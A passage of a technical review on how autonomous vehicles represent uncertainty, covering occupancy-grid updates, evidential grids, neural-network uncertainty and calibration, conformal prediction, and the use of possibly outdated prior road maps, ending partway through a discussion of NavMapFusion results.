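Real readings contain errors, so the software has to combine many of them. For a reading z, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a cell is occupied:

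P(occupied | z) / P(free | z) = [P(z | occupied) / P(z | free)] × [P(occupied) / P(free)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. If p is the probability that the cell is occupied and L = ln(p / (1 − p)) is its log-odds, then

L_new = L_old + ln[P(z | occupied) / P(z | free)]

A cell with an occupancy probability of 0.5 has a log-odds of 0. A reading that would raise the probability to 0.7 adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds. An equally strong reading that the cell is free, which would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, subtracts the same amount. After both readings, the cell is back at 0.5, the same value as a cell that no beam has reached. A thousand readings of each kind would give the same result. A planner that receives only this probability cannot distinguish a wire fence that stops half the beams from the hidden space behind a van.

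The result can be worse when the readings do not balance. *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2020) examines cells that are only partly filled, for example by a bush. Suppose the bush fills 40% of a cell, so 40 of 100 beams stop there and 60 pass through. With the weights above, the log-odds falls to −17 and the probability of occupancy to about 1 in 23 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a cell is either completely full or completely empty, so it treats the 40 hits as errors.

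*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes an open-source mapping library that distinguishes never-observed space from free and occupied space. The library creates a record for a voxel only when the first reading arrives, so a missing record means "never observed", while a record with an occupancy probability of 0.5 means that readings conflict. This works only if the planning software checks for missing records instead of filling in 0.5. *UFOMap* (2020), an extension of the library, stores occupied, free and unknown as three explicit states and uses less memory than OctoMap. Neither scheme distinguishes a voxel with two conflicting readings from one with two thousand conflicting readings.

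### Evidential grids

Each cell in an evidential grid stores three weights that add up to 1, one each for "occupied", "free" and "undecided" (either free or occupied). The idea comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which evidence can support a set of possibilities as a whole. A never-observed cell has all its weight on "undecided".

To combine two readings, Dempster's rule multiplies each weight in one by each weight in the other. Suppose one reading puts 0.6 on occupied, the other puts 0.6 on free, and each leaves 0.4 undecided:

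| | Second reading: free, 0.6 | Second reading: undecided, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading: occupied, 0.6 | Contradiction, 0.36 | Occupied, 0.24 |
| First reading: undecided, 0.4 | Free, 0.24 | Undecided, 0.16 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.36 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.64 so that they add up to 1. The cell ends with 0.375 on occupied, 0.375 on free and 0.25 undecided, while a never-observed cell stays wholly undecided. If the software then converts the weights to a single probability in the usual way, by splitting the undecided part equally between occupied and free, both cells come out at 0.5 and the difference between them is lost.

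In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh objected that this division in Dempster's rule hides conflict. Suppose two readings, each with a weight of 0.99, contradict each other. The conflict is 0.98, and after the division the cell holds about 0.497 occupied, 0.497 free and 0.005 undecided. Ten readings with weights of 0.6, five for occupied and five for free, lead to almost exactly the same three numbers. Yet the first case suggests a broken sensor or something that moved, while the second could be a bush.

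Software can avoid this loss by storing the contradiction before dividing, and some researchers have used the stored value to detect moving objects. Yager's rule instead adds the contradiction to the undecided weight, raising it to 0.52 in the worked example. That avoids false confidence, but it makes a contested cell look more like a never-observed one. In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) found that Yager's rule also made obstacle edges 24% to 31% less sharp in simulation than Dempster's rule did.

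### Counting readings instead

It is simpler to count. The University of Washington's *Mapping*, a set of lecture slides, divides the number of beams that stopped in a cell by the number that stopped there or passed through. The bush then gets 0.4, and a never-observed cell gets 0/0, which is at least hard to mistake for a measurement. *Automotive Collision Risk Estimation Under Cooperative Sensing* (2020) uses a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible occupancy rates from 0 to 1. It starts flat and narrows as readings arrive. If each reading counts as one full observation, the methods compare as follows:

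| Stored in the cell | No readings | One hit, one miss | Five hits, five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evidential weights: occupied, free, undecided | 0, 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.497, 0.497, 0.005 |
| Hits and misses | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Standard deviation of the Beta distribution | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Counts can exaggerate the evidence too, because repeated readings from the same spot share any systematic error.

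Berlenko and Krinkin make a good case that evidential grids have looked better than they are. In their first experiment with several robots, the evidential map had 12% sharper obstacle edges than the log-odds map. They then adjusted the weights so that any single reading produced the same probability in both, and the evidential map's edges became 22% less sharp. On real lidar data from two buildings, the log-odds maps classified 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more cells correctly. The difference hardly affected navigation. A planner found a route on both kinds of map in 99.8% of 500 simulated cases, and most of the routes were identical. Their result depends partly on how they matched the readings, since another method gave the evidential map slightly sharper edges.

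They recommend log-odds, with a count if the vehicle must track how much evidence each cell has. But all their accuracy measures used a single probability per cell, and their tests on real data left out poorly observed cells. They acknowledge that they therefore did not test the case in which the undecided weight should help most.

### Thin walls and moving objects

All these methods normally update each cell without considering its neighbours. Elfes explains that a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 2^10,000 possible arrangements, far too many to compare, while treating the cells as independent requires only 10,000 estimates. He considered this simplification adequate for most robot tasks, though not for recovering precise shapes.

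The assumption makes thin walls, for example, hard to map. *Learning Continuous Occupancy Maps with the Ising Process Model* (O'Dell, Renton and Wills, 2019) describes a robot that scans a wall from both sides. More readings do not improve the grid's map of the wall, because they conflict inside cells whose boundaries don't match the wall's surfaces.

A thin wall can gradually vanish from an occupancy map even though the sensor keeps detecting it. Suppose a wall 5 cm thick runs through cells 10 cm wide. Beams that strike it head-on count as hits, but beams at a shallow angle can cross the empty part of one cell and stop in the next, so they count as misses in the first. OctoMap adds 0.85 to a cell's log-odds of being occupied for each hit and subtracts 0.4 for each miss, so three misses for every hit lower the total by 0.35. Hornung and colleagues noticed such holes in flat surfaces and changed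 the update so that a cell containing a hit cannot also receive a miss from the same scan, though misses from later scans can still erode the wall.

Smaller cells fit the wall better but can lose information. If ten beams hit a 1 m length of wall, they can mark all ten of its 10 cm cells, but at most ten of its fifty 2 cm cells. The other forty gain nothing from the hits beside them because the grid treats each cell as independent. O'Dell and colleagues replaced the cells with a continuous map in which each reading also affects nearby points. In simulation, their map wrongly marked 3.8% of free space as occupied, compared with 6.5% for a grid, when each was set to detect 95% of occupied space. However, the continuous map has to keep every reading to estimate new points. In *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (2019), Robbiano, Chong and colleagues kept the cells but stopped treating them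 as independent, and got fewer false alarms and fewer missed obstacles from fewer observations.

Moving objects are a more urgent problem. Suppose a lidar scans a clear patch of road ten times a second for 10 seconds. With OctoMap's weights, 100 misses bring the log-odds of the cell being occupied to −40. If a pedestrian then steps onto the patch, it takes 48 hits, or 4.8 seconds, before the grid shows the cell as more likely occupied than free. OctoMap avoids this delay by keeping the log-odds between −2 and 3.5, so three hits are enough. When a car drives off after waiting for 10 seconds, these limits also let the cell clear within 0.9 seconds instead of 21. But they also keep the cell's probability of being occupied from falling below 12%, however many times the lidar finds it empty. A planner should not treat this 12% as a measured risk, because it comes from a limit chosen to make the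 map respond quickly.

If the only object present has moved from one cell to the next, the first cell must be free, but an update that treats cells as independent cannot use that fact, as the University of Washington slides point out. *Object-Oriented Grid Mapping in Dynamic Environments* (2023) models the dependencies between cells, so a reading in one cell can change the estimate for another. *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2016) represents the occupied weight with particles that can move between cells, and updates the free weight as in an ordinary grid.

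### What distance fields leave out

A distance field stores the distance from each point to the nearest surface, often with a negative sign for points behind the surface. When planning, the vehicle can look up its clearance directly instead of searching the surrounding cells. However, the field stores a distance instead of an occupancy probability, so it doesn't record how strong the evidence for the surface is unless the software stores that separately.

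The stored clearance is the distance to the nearest surface the sensors have detected, and there may be a nearer one they haven't. If a vehicle is 3 m from a wall and 0.5 m from the edge of the hidden space behind a van, its stored clearance is 3 m. It would be 0.5 m if the software counted never-observed cells as obstacles.

Distance fields can distinguish free from unknown space by storing a count of the readings at each point, so Hornung and colleagues' claim that surface maps cannot do this is too broad. But to save memory, many fields store distances only in a narrow band around surfaces, which can leave both clear air and never-observed space blank. *Efficient Octree-Based Volumetric SLAM* offers an occupancy map as an alternative to these truncated fields, because planners need free space marked explicitly.

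### Occupancy from a neural network

Learned occupancy networks estimate a three-dimensional grid directly from camera images. *SUG-Occ* (2026) gives each voxel a category such as car, pedestrian, vegetation or free space. Planners can use these categories, which an ordinary occupancy grid lacks. But such a network must assign a category even to voxels that no camera can see, based on patterns in its training data. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) addresses part of this problem by using evidential weights in the training data, so that poorly observed voxels can be undecided instead of free.

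*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns et al., 2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to a network that uses images from six cameras to assign one of 17 categories to each of 640,000 voxels, each 0.5 m wide. It fits a multivariate Gaussian for each category to the feature vectors that the network computes for voxels in the training images. During a drive, a voxel gets a high epistemic uncertainty if its feature vector is far from all 17 Gaussians.

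Heidrich and colleagues tested the new method with fog, snow, missing cameras and other faults. The faulty scene had higher average uncertainty than a clean one in about 80% of comparisons. An ensemble of five networks reached 70% and took more than four times as long to run. When they corrupted only the front camera and scored that region, the new method's figure fell to 58%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The method can therefore help detect that something is wrong with the images, but it is poor at showing where, and a planner needs the location to steer around the doubtful space. They could not test individual voxels because no suitable data set existed.

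Using the uncertainty to adjust the network's confidence cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on faulty images from 3.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Most voxels in a street are empty air, so an average over all of them is probably a poor guide to the few that contain a cyclist. The method measures how unfamiliar a voxel's description is, not whether a camera could see the voxel. The space behind a parked van is common in the training data, so its uncertainty could well be low even when no camera can see it.

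### The same unseen cell with and without a prior map

A vehicle with a prior map can start with probabilities from the map instead of 50% in every cell. Elfes suggests loading building plans or orbital maps into the grid, either as starting values or as one more source of evidence. Suppose a map made last year gives each cell of a street a 5% probability of being occupied, and a van now blocks the view of some of them. The cells behind the van are at 5% in a grid started from the map and 50% in one started without it, and neither number includes any data from today's sensors.

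The map's 5% is good evidence that the cell contains no wall, since walls rarely appear overnight, but poor evidence that it contains no pedestrian, since a pedestrian could have arrived after the area was mapped last year. The map also delays detection of the van. A reading that would raise a cell with no map data to 70% raises the mapped cell to only 11%, and it takes four such readings to pass 50%.

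The vehicle can use the map's information while keeping it distinct from fresh observations. In *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020) addressed a similar problem with a neural network's estimates by using the undecided weight to show which cells the range sensor had also checked. With a stored map, the software could assign 0.6 to free and leave 0.4 undecided. One reading from today with the same weights would lower the undecided weight to 0.16, while the cells behind the van would stay at 0.4. A count of readings from the current drive would also distinguish those cells, because their count would still be zero.

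## What learned perception can report about its own errors

Engineers can measure a range sensor's noise on a test bench and use the result in a filter or a grid. A neural network's error varies far more from one input to the next. A network that locates cars in camera images might place a car to within 20 cm in daylight but be 2 m off in fog, so each output needs its own uncertainty estimate.

### Five ways to get an uncertainty from a network

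The cheapest way is to train the network to predict the size of its own error. A detector that outputs an object's position x̂ also outputs a variance σ². For each training example with true position x, the training procedure penalises

(x̂ − x)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

If the position is off by 1 m, the penalty is 47.7 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 m, 0.5 for 1 m and 2.3 for 10 m. Because the penalty is higher when the standard deviation is too small or too large, the network learns to output larger variances for objects such as distant or half-hidden cars. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods for driving, warns that these variances can be wrong for inputs noisier than anything in the training data.

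An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a car as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, each with a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 m. The average of their predicted variances is 0.25 m², which is the aleatoric part. The variance among the five distances is 2 m², which is the epistemic part. The total variance is 2.25 m², which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 m.

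Dropout at run time produces a similar spread of outputs from one network. During training, many networks switch off a random fraction of their internal units for each example, which keeps them from depending too much on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but if they leave it on and process the same image several times, each pass uses a slightly different network and the outputs vary. How much they vary also depends on the fraction switched off, which engineers often set by hand.

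An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. With K classes, the undecided share is K divided by the sum of K and the total evidence. For three classes with evidence of 30 each, every class gets a probability of one third and the undecided share is 3%. With no evidence, the probabilities are the same, but the undecided share is 100%. A grid cell with conflicting readings differs from a never-observed cell in the same way. However, a grid counts readings, while a network's evidence is a learned output, and the network cannot learn from its training data how low the evidence should be for objects missing from that data.

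Heidrich and colleagues used the last method, feature density, for voxels. An input whose features are far from those in the training data has a low density and counts as unfamiliar. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to whole objects, each described by 256 numbers, and compares them only with training objects that were detected correctly.

| Method | Uncertainty it aims at | Extra cost at run time |
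|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | Aleatoric | Almost none |
| Ensemble of five networks | Both, if each network also predicts a variance | Five times the computation and memory |
| Dropout with 32 passes | Epistemic | Up to 32 times the computation, little memory |
| Evidential output | Both | Almost none |
| Feature density | Epistemic | 0.6 to 9 milliseconds per 300 objects for Beemelmanns and colleagues |

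Repeated passes can be too slow for a moving vehicle. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a large camera detector took at least 0.15 seconds per image on a laptop. At that speed, 32 passes in a row would take almost 5 seconds.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that, for example, 90% of the labels it outputs with 90% confidence are correct. Position estimates are calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the true position 90% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

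The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores each output separately. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. Both measures are better when they are lower, but they can disagree. Suppose three classifiers each decide whether 100 objects are pedestrians:

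| Confidence in every answer | Correct answers | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 93% | 98 | 5 points | 0.12 |
| 99.99% | 98 | 2 points | 0.18 |

A classifier that guesses can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. Raising a good classifier's confidence from 93% to 99.99% improves its ECE but increases its negative log-likelihood (NLL) by half, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 1 in 10,000 in the two cases it gets wrong. For a vehicle, those two errors could matter more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

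Beemelmanns and colleagues found that a training method meant to improve a camera detector's calibration raised one measure of calibration error from 8.6% to 9.6% and lowered another from 27.2% to 24.5%. The first measure compares the detector's confidence with the share of its boxes that match a real object. The second also takes into account how accurately each box is placed.

For positions, the 2026 test compared how often intervals should have contained the true value with how often they did, and averaged the gap over every level from 0 to 100%. The average gap was 4% for predicted variances, 29% for an ensemble of six networks and 36% for six dropout passes. The ensemble also lowered the detector's accuracy from 38.3 to 33.2 on a standard 100-point scale. These calibration results are almost the reverse of those in the 2020 survey, in which Arnez and colleagues rated the calibration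 of ensembles as good and that of predicted variances as bad. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Several networks' estimates of a steering angle are easy to average, but averaging boxes first requires deciding which ones belong to the same object. In the 2026 test, this step often merged neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones.

Engineers can also correct a network's confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a rising, step-shaped curve that maps the network's confidence to the share of its answers that are correct. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such a curve for each class on held-out data, which cut a camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0%. On images with faults such as snow or changed brightness, the error was 7.4% with the correction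 and 13.0% without it. They write that standard corrections barely help under such faults, but their results support this only for corrections that treat all classes alike.

### Confident about something unfamiliar

A well-calibrated network can still be confidently wrong about a kind of object that was not in its training data. Suppose a classifier has three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the camera picks up a horse-drawn carriage. The network produces raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. Softmax, the standard way to convert scores to probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "car" a probability of 99%. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any to "something else". An ensemble may not help, because its networks all learned from the same data and may agree on "car".

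Low confidence differs from low feature density. A pedestrian at dusk, 80 m away, may get only 55% confidence even though the training data include thousands of such pedestrians. The feature density would be high for this pedestrian and ideally low for the carriage. But the density depends on which features the network retains. If wheels and a boxy outline were enough to recognise lorries in training, the network may reduce the carriage to those same features, and its density will then be high too.

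Beemelmanns and colleagues used density to lower a detector's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. On faulty camera images, this reduced the lowest corrected calibration error only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%. The error fell more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Neither test measured whether density reveals object types missing from the training data.

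It also helps to separate uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is, as *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does in a driving system that screens for unknown objects. A lidar may measure the carriage's position to within a few centimetres while the classifier has no suitable label for it. The position is enough to avoid hitting the carriage now, but not to predict how it will move. Conversely, *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* warns that in unfamiliar conditions, networks that estimate distance from a single camera can place a correctly labelled object at the wrong distance with high confidence.

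The detector gives none of these signals for an object it misses entirely, because there is no box to attach a variance or density to. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects, even when the researchers accepted every box with a confidence of at least 0.1%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to give a probabilistic guarantee about its next one. It works with any trained model and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the engineers want an interval that contains the true distance at least 90% of the time. The allowed miss rate α is then 0.1.

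1. They collect n cases that the network did not train on and for which they have the true distance, say 99.
2. For each case, they compute a score that is larger when the network is more wrong. Here it is the absolute error in metres.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. Suppose it is 0.6 m.
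4. For each new pedestrian, the system outputs the estimated distance plus or minus 0.6 m.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new pedestrian's error together with the other 99. If the new case could equally well have been any of the 100, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It then has at least a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than 0.6 m. The premise that the cases are interchangeable in this way is called exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it more formally as the condition that the joint probability distribution of all the scores stays the same when they are reordered.

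Stricter guarantees need more data. A finite interval with a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases, and one with a 99.9999% guarantee requires at least 999,999. Consecutive video frames of the same pedestrian have similar errors, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand separate cases.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If a fifth of the driving is at night, 95% coverage by day and 70% at night average to 90%. It also averages over possible sets of calibration data, so an unlucky set can give an interval that is too narrow for every later drive.

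### Perceive with Confidence

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), an early use of conformal prediction in robot navigation, deals with unlucky calibration sets and a problem specific to robots. In its experiments, a four-legged robot crossed rooms full of chairs. An existing detector drew a three-dimensional box around each chair, and the goal was to enlarge the boxes just enough to enclose all the chairs in at least 85% of new rooms.

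Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, and therefore the images it takes, so errors from the old route are no longer exchangeable with errors from the new one. Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by computing one score per room instead of one per image. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they ran the detector from up to 2,000 sampled positions and found the smallest margin that made the boxes enclose every visible chair from all of those positions. That margin was the room's score, and it does not depend on the route. To be 99% sure that their 400 rooms were not an unlucky set, they also had to choose the overall margin roughly as if the limit were 11%.

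The resulting margin was 0.75 m on each side, which makes a chair 0.5 m wide occupy 2 m. Boxes that large would leave the robot few gaps, so it treats as occupied only the space that every set of boxes so far has covered. If each set encloses the chair, so does their overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the robot views the chair from new angles. A planner then keeps the robot within the space identified as free.

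The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. For comparison, Dixit and colleagues also tested a margin of only 0.05 m, computed from errors averaged over rooms and positions. With this margin, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of the rooms and hit a chair in 14%. When they changed one planner setting but kept the same perception system, these figures became 64% and 2%. This supports their case for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the route.

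In 30 real layouts, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with a margin of 0.73 m, but hit a chair in half of the trials with the averaged margin. The comparison is convincing, but 3 failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%, so the trials cannot confirm the 15% limit. The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these trials, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had one to five chairs, while the real ones had four to eight. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still.

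Data can be as valuable for calibration as for training. With 200 rooms for improving the detector and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of simulated rooms. With a split of 300 and 100, the margin was 0.93 m and the success rate was 76%.

### When the new environment differs

A new environment breaks exchangeability if it changes how large the errors tend to be. Suppose a network's distance errors follow a bell curve and engineers calibrate a 90% interval in clear weather. If fog doubles the standard deviation, intervals of the same width contain the true distance only 59% of the time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice, and shows how to estimate the loss of coverage from new inputs without their true answers, which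 a vehicle rarely gets while driving.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on real driving images. They used conformal risk control, a version of the method that limits an average loss, here the fraction of objects missed in each image. They chose the detector's confidence threshold on clear daytime images to keep this fraction below 20%. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner could treat that many detections as real obstacles, so the detector's output can be almost useless even when the guarantee holds. To use separate thresholds, the vehicle must also recognise which conditions it is in, and the weather classifiers that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

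Robust conformal prediction enlarges its prediction regions according to how far conditions have shifted from the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to predictions of where other road users will go. The system measures how fast they are moving sideways, generates synthetic prediction errors for that kind of traffic, and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors. In ten simulated settings with progressively larger shifts, the robust regions kept their 90% coverage, while regions from a single fixed calibration did not. However, the margin depends on an estimate of the shift's size, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge cannot be known without some prior knowledge. For a setting with no data, they use data from the most similar settings.

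*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with shifts that the vehicle causes by changing how it drives. The method raises the old threshold by a bound on how much the new driving policy can change the scores. It needs no data from the new policy, but it works only if engineers can calculate the bound.

The interval can also vary with each input. If engineers divide each calibration error by the network's own uncertainty estimate before sorting, the resulting threshold is a multiplier for that estimate, so inputs the network is less certain about get wider intervals. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) builds on this idea to enlarge a vehicle's safety margin for unfamiliar measurements. Because the margin depends on the network's uncertainty estimate, a carriage that looks like an ordinary car to the network would get an ordinary margin. *Local Conformal Calibration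 of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses data from places that look similar to extend guarantees about a vehicle's motion to a new place. Black ice would be difficult for this method because it can look like wet asphalt.

Online conformal prediction corrects the interval during the drive, without assuming exchangeability. After each prediction, it updates its working miss rate a by

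a_new = a_old + γ · (α − miss)

where α is the target, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if not. A lower working rate produces a wider interval. This keeps the long-run average near the target, but the average can hide a storm in which the interval is wrong almost every time. The update also needs the true answer after every prediction. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) works around this by checking predictions over the most recent stretch of time and using the delayed result for the next one.

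A run of misses can push the working rate below zero. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.05, each miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points, so three in a row take it from 10% to −3.5%. When the rate is negative, the method has to return an infinite interval. *CoCoNav* (2026) reports that in tests of robots moving through crowds, an adaptive method of this type repeatedly ended up with infinite uncertainty after conditions changed, probably for this reason.

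*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, though it does not cover driving. It tested 12 methods, including ensembles, dropout and conformal prediction, on seven data sets on subjects such as concrete strength and aircraft engines. The target for every method was 95% coverage. When the test cases resembled the training cases, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every data set. When the test cases lay outside the training range or came from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from training, the 11 methods that always give an answer averaged only 40% to 75% coverage, and none was consistently better than the others. Tuning a method on the original data did not help predict its performance after such a large shift.

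After the shift, ensembles still assigned larger uncertainties to worse predictions, but the uncertainties were too small. If this carries over to driving, a vehicle in a new environment could use an ensemble's spread as a warning to slow down, but should not use it as an estimate of the prediction error in metres.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones and returns an unlimited interval when too few do. After a large shift, it returned unlimited intervals for 85% of the test cases on average. Lawal and colleagues regard this as a legitimate safety response, although a vehicle that stopped each time would make little progress in a new environment. The method's finite intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time overall, but on the concrete data there were few of them and they contained it only 67%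 of the time.

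## Stored road maps that may be wrong

Learned detectors tend to do worst in conditions that were rare in their training data, such as fog or an unfamiliar city, but a road map made before the drive is unaffected by the weather. A high-definition (HD) map supplies the lanes, road boundaries and crossings around the car. It can also store rules that are hard to read from the road, such as which traffic light applies to which lane, and it covers the road beyond the next bend, out of the sensors' view. Ordinary navigation maps cover far more roads, but they typically show each road as a single line, without lanes.

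Either kind of map can be out of date, incomplete or misplaced. An out-of-date map may show a lane that a road crew has since closed or repainted, and an incomplete one may lack a side road. A map is misplaced when the car has misjudged its own position or heading, so every line appears in the wrong place even if the map itself is correct. With a heading error of 2.5 degrees, a line 30 m ahead appears 1.3 m to the side of its true position.

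### Weighing the map against the cameras

Suppose the map places a lane line 1.8 m to the car's left, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m that includes the car's own position error. The camera measures 0.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A Kalman filter weights each figure by the inverse of its variance and estimates 1.6 m, with a standard deviation of 0.09 m. If a crew has repainted the line where the camera measured it, this estimate is wrong by 0.8 m, about nine times its standard deviation.

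The filter goes wrong because it treats the map as a slightly noisy reading of today's road. A map's errors are usually small, but occasionally it shows a road layout that no longer exists. Software can represent this by allowing, say, a 1% probability that the line has moved to anywhere in a strip 4 m wide. If the camera and the map disagree by 1 m, which is very unlikely when the map is current, the probability that the line has moved rises from 1% to 97%, and the software should follow the camera. If they disagree by 0.5 m, the probability rises to only 1.7% and the estimate stays close to the map, so the software would miss a real move of half a metre, at least on the first reading.

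Neural networks can weigh stored data in a similar way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, combined camera images with satellite images that the car stores in advance. At each point on the ground, the network computes

fused = (r_cam · F_cam + r_sat · F_sat) / (r_cam + r_sat)

where F_cam and F_sat are the features from the two sources. Each r is the highest confidence with which that source alone indicates a divider, boundary or crossing at that point. If rain lowers the camera's confidence to 0.3 while the satellite image gives 0.9, the satellite image gets 75% of the weight.

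This works well when the cameras fail, but the formula doesn't account for the age of the satellite image. The weights reflect how clearly each source shows a marking, not whether the marking is still there, so a sharp image of a junction's old layout would still produce a confidence of 0.9.

### The argument for carrying a map

The argument that a prior map makes driving more robust needs four premises:

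1. The map contains information that the sensors lack at that moment.
2. The map and the sensors rarely fail together.
3. When they disagree, the vehicle can usually work out which one is wrong.
4. A more accurate picture of the road leads to safer driving.

There is good evidence that even a crude map adds information. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a network six camera images and the road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. The network draws a detailed map of the dividers, boundaries and crossings around the car. During training, it learns to remove random noise added to correct maps. In use, it starts from pure noise and refines it into a map over a few steps, using the road lines and camera images at each one.

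The researchers scored the drawn maps by mean average precision, which falls when the network misses lines or invents them. A drawn line counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real one, within 1 to 2 m in the main tests. A score of 22% therefore doesn't mean that 22% of the lines are right. The test locations were all separate from the training locations. The gain from the coarse map depended strongly on the size of the area:

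| Length of the area drawn | Score without a map | Score with the coarse map | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35.6% | 35.6% | 0% |
| 80 m | 20.9% | 21.9% | 5% |
| 100 m | 22.4% | 26.6% | 19% |
| 120 m | 11.8% | 18.0% | 53% |
| 150 m | 6.1% | 9.6% | 57% |

The car is in the middle of each area, so the longest area, at 150 m, reaches 75 m ahead. Close to the car, the cameras already provide everything the coarse map could add. The map helps more farther away, because distant or hidden road takes up few pixels or none in the camera images. The researchers used stricter distance limits for the first two rows, so scores from different rows are not directly comparable. The 57% gain at 150 m only raises a very poor score to a slightly less poor one.

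At 100 m, the map helped most with road boundaries and crossings, raising their scores from 22.2% to 29.0% and from 23.4% to 28.1%, respectively. The score for lane dividers, which a single line per road does not show, rose only from 21.6% to 22.8%. In the larger areas, the score for dividers rose much more in relative terms, from 7.7% to 14.0% at 120 m and from 4.2% to 8.2% at 150 m.

Whether maps and sensors fail separately depends on the cause of the failure. When Kim and colleagues blacked out all six cameras, a camera-only network's score fell from 40.3% to 0.1%, while a version of their network with satellite images fell only from 47.3% to 40.1%. Another network, which used a coarse navigation map, fell from 25.8% to 4.0%, so road lines alone are a poor substitute for camera images. Stored data can therefore remain useful when cameras fail. But the network received a satellite image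 centred on the car's location, and a real car with no working cameras would have to find that location with its other sensors.

Roadworks can make the stored map wrong and also cause detector errors, because they change the road and fill it with cones, temporary signs and odd lane shapes that may be rare in the detector's training data. A calculation that treats the two errors as independent would be overconfident where the road has changed.

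### What NavMapFusion did with a wrong map

The hardest premise to defend is that a vehicle can tell when its map is wrong. Monninger and colleagues expected their method to help, since a network trained to remove noise might also suppress outdated lines as noise. They tested this by replacing correct maps of 100 m areas with maps of other places. In one test, the wrong map came from another place in the driving recordings. In the other, it came from a random point in the mapped area, which might not be near a road. They then retrained the network with wrong maps in 10% of the examples.

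| Source of the wrong map | Wrong maps in training | Score with a correct map | Score with a wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place in the recordings | None | 26.6% | 17.8% |
| Another place in the recordings | 10% | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| A random point | None | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| A random point | 10% | 25.9% | 24.4% |

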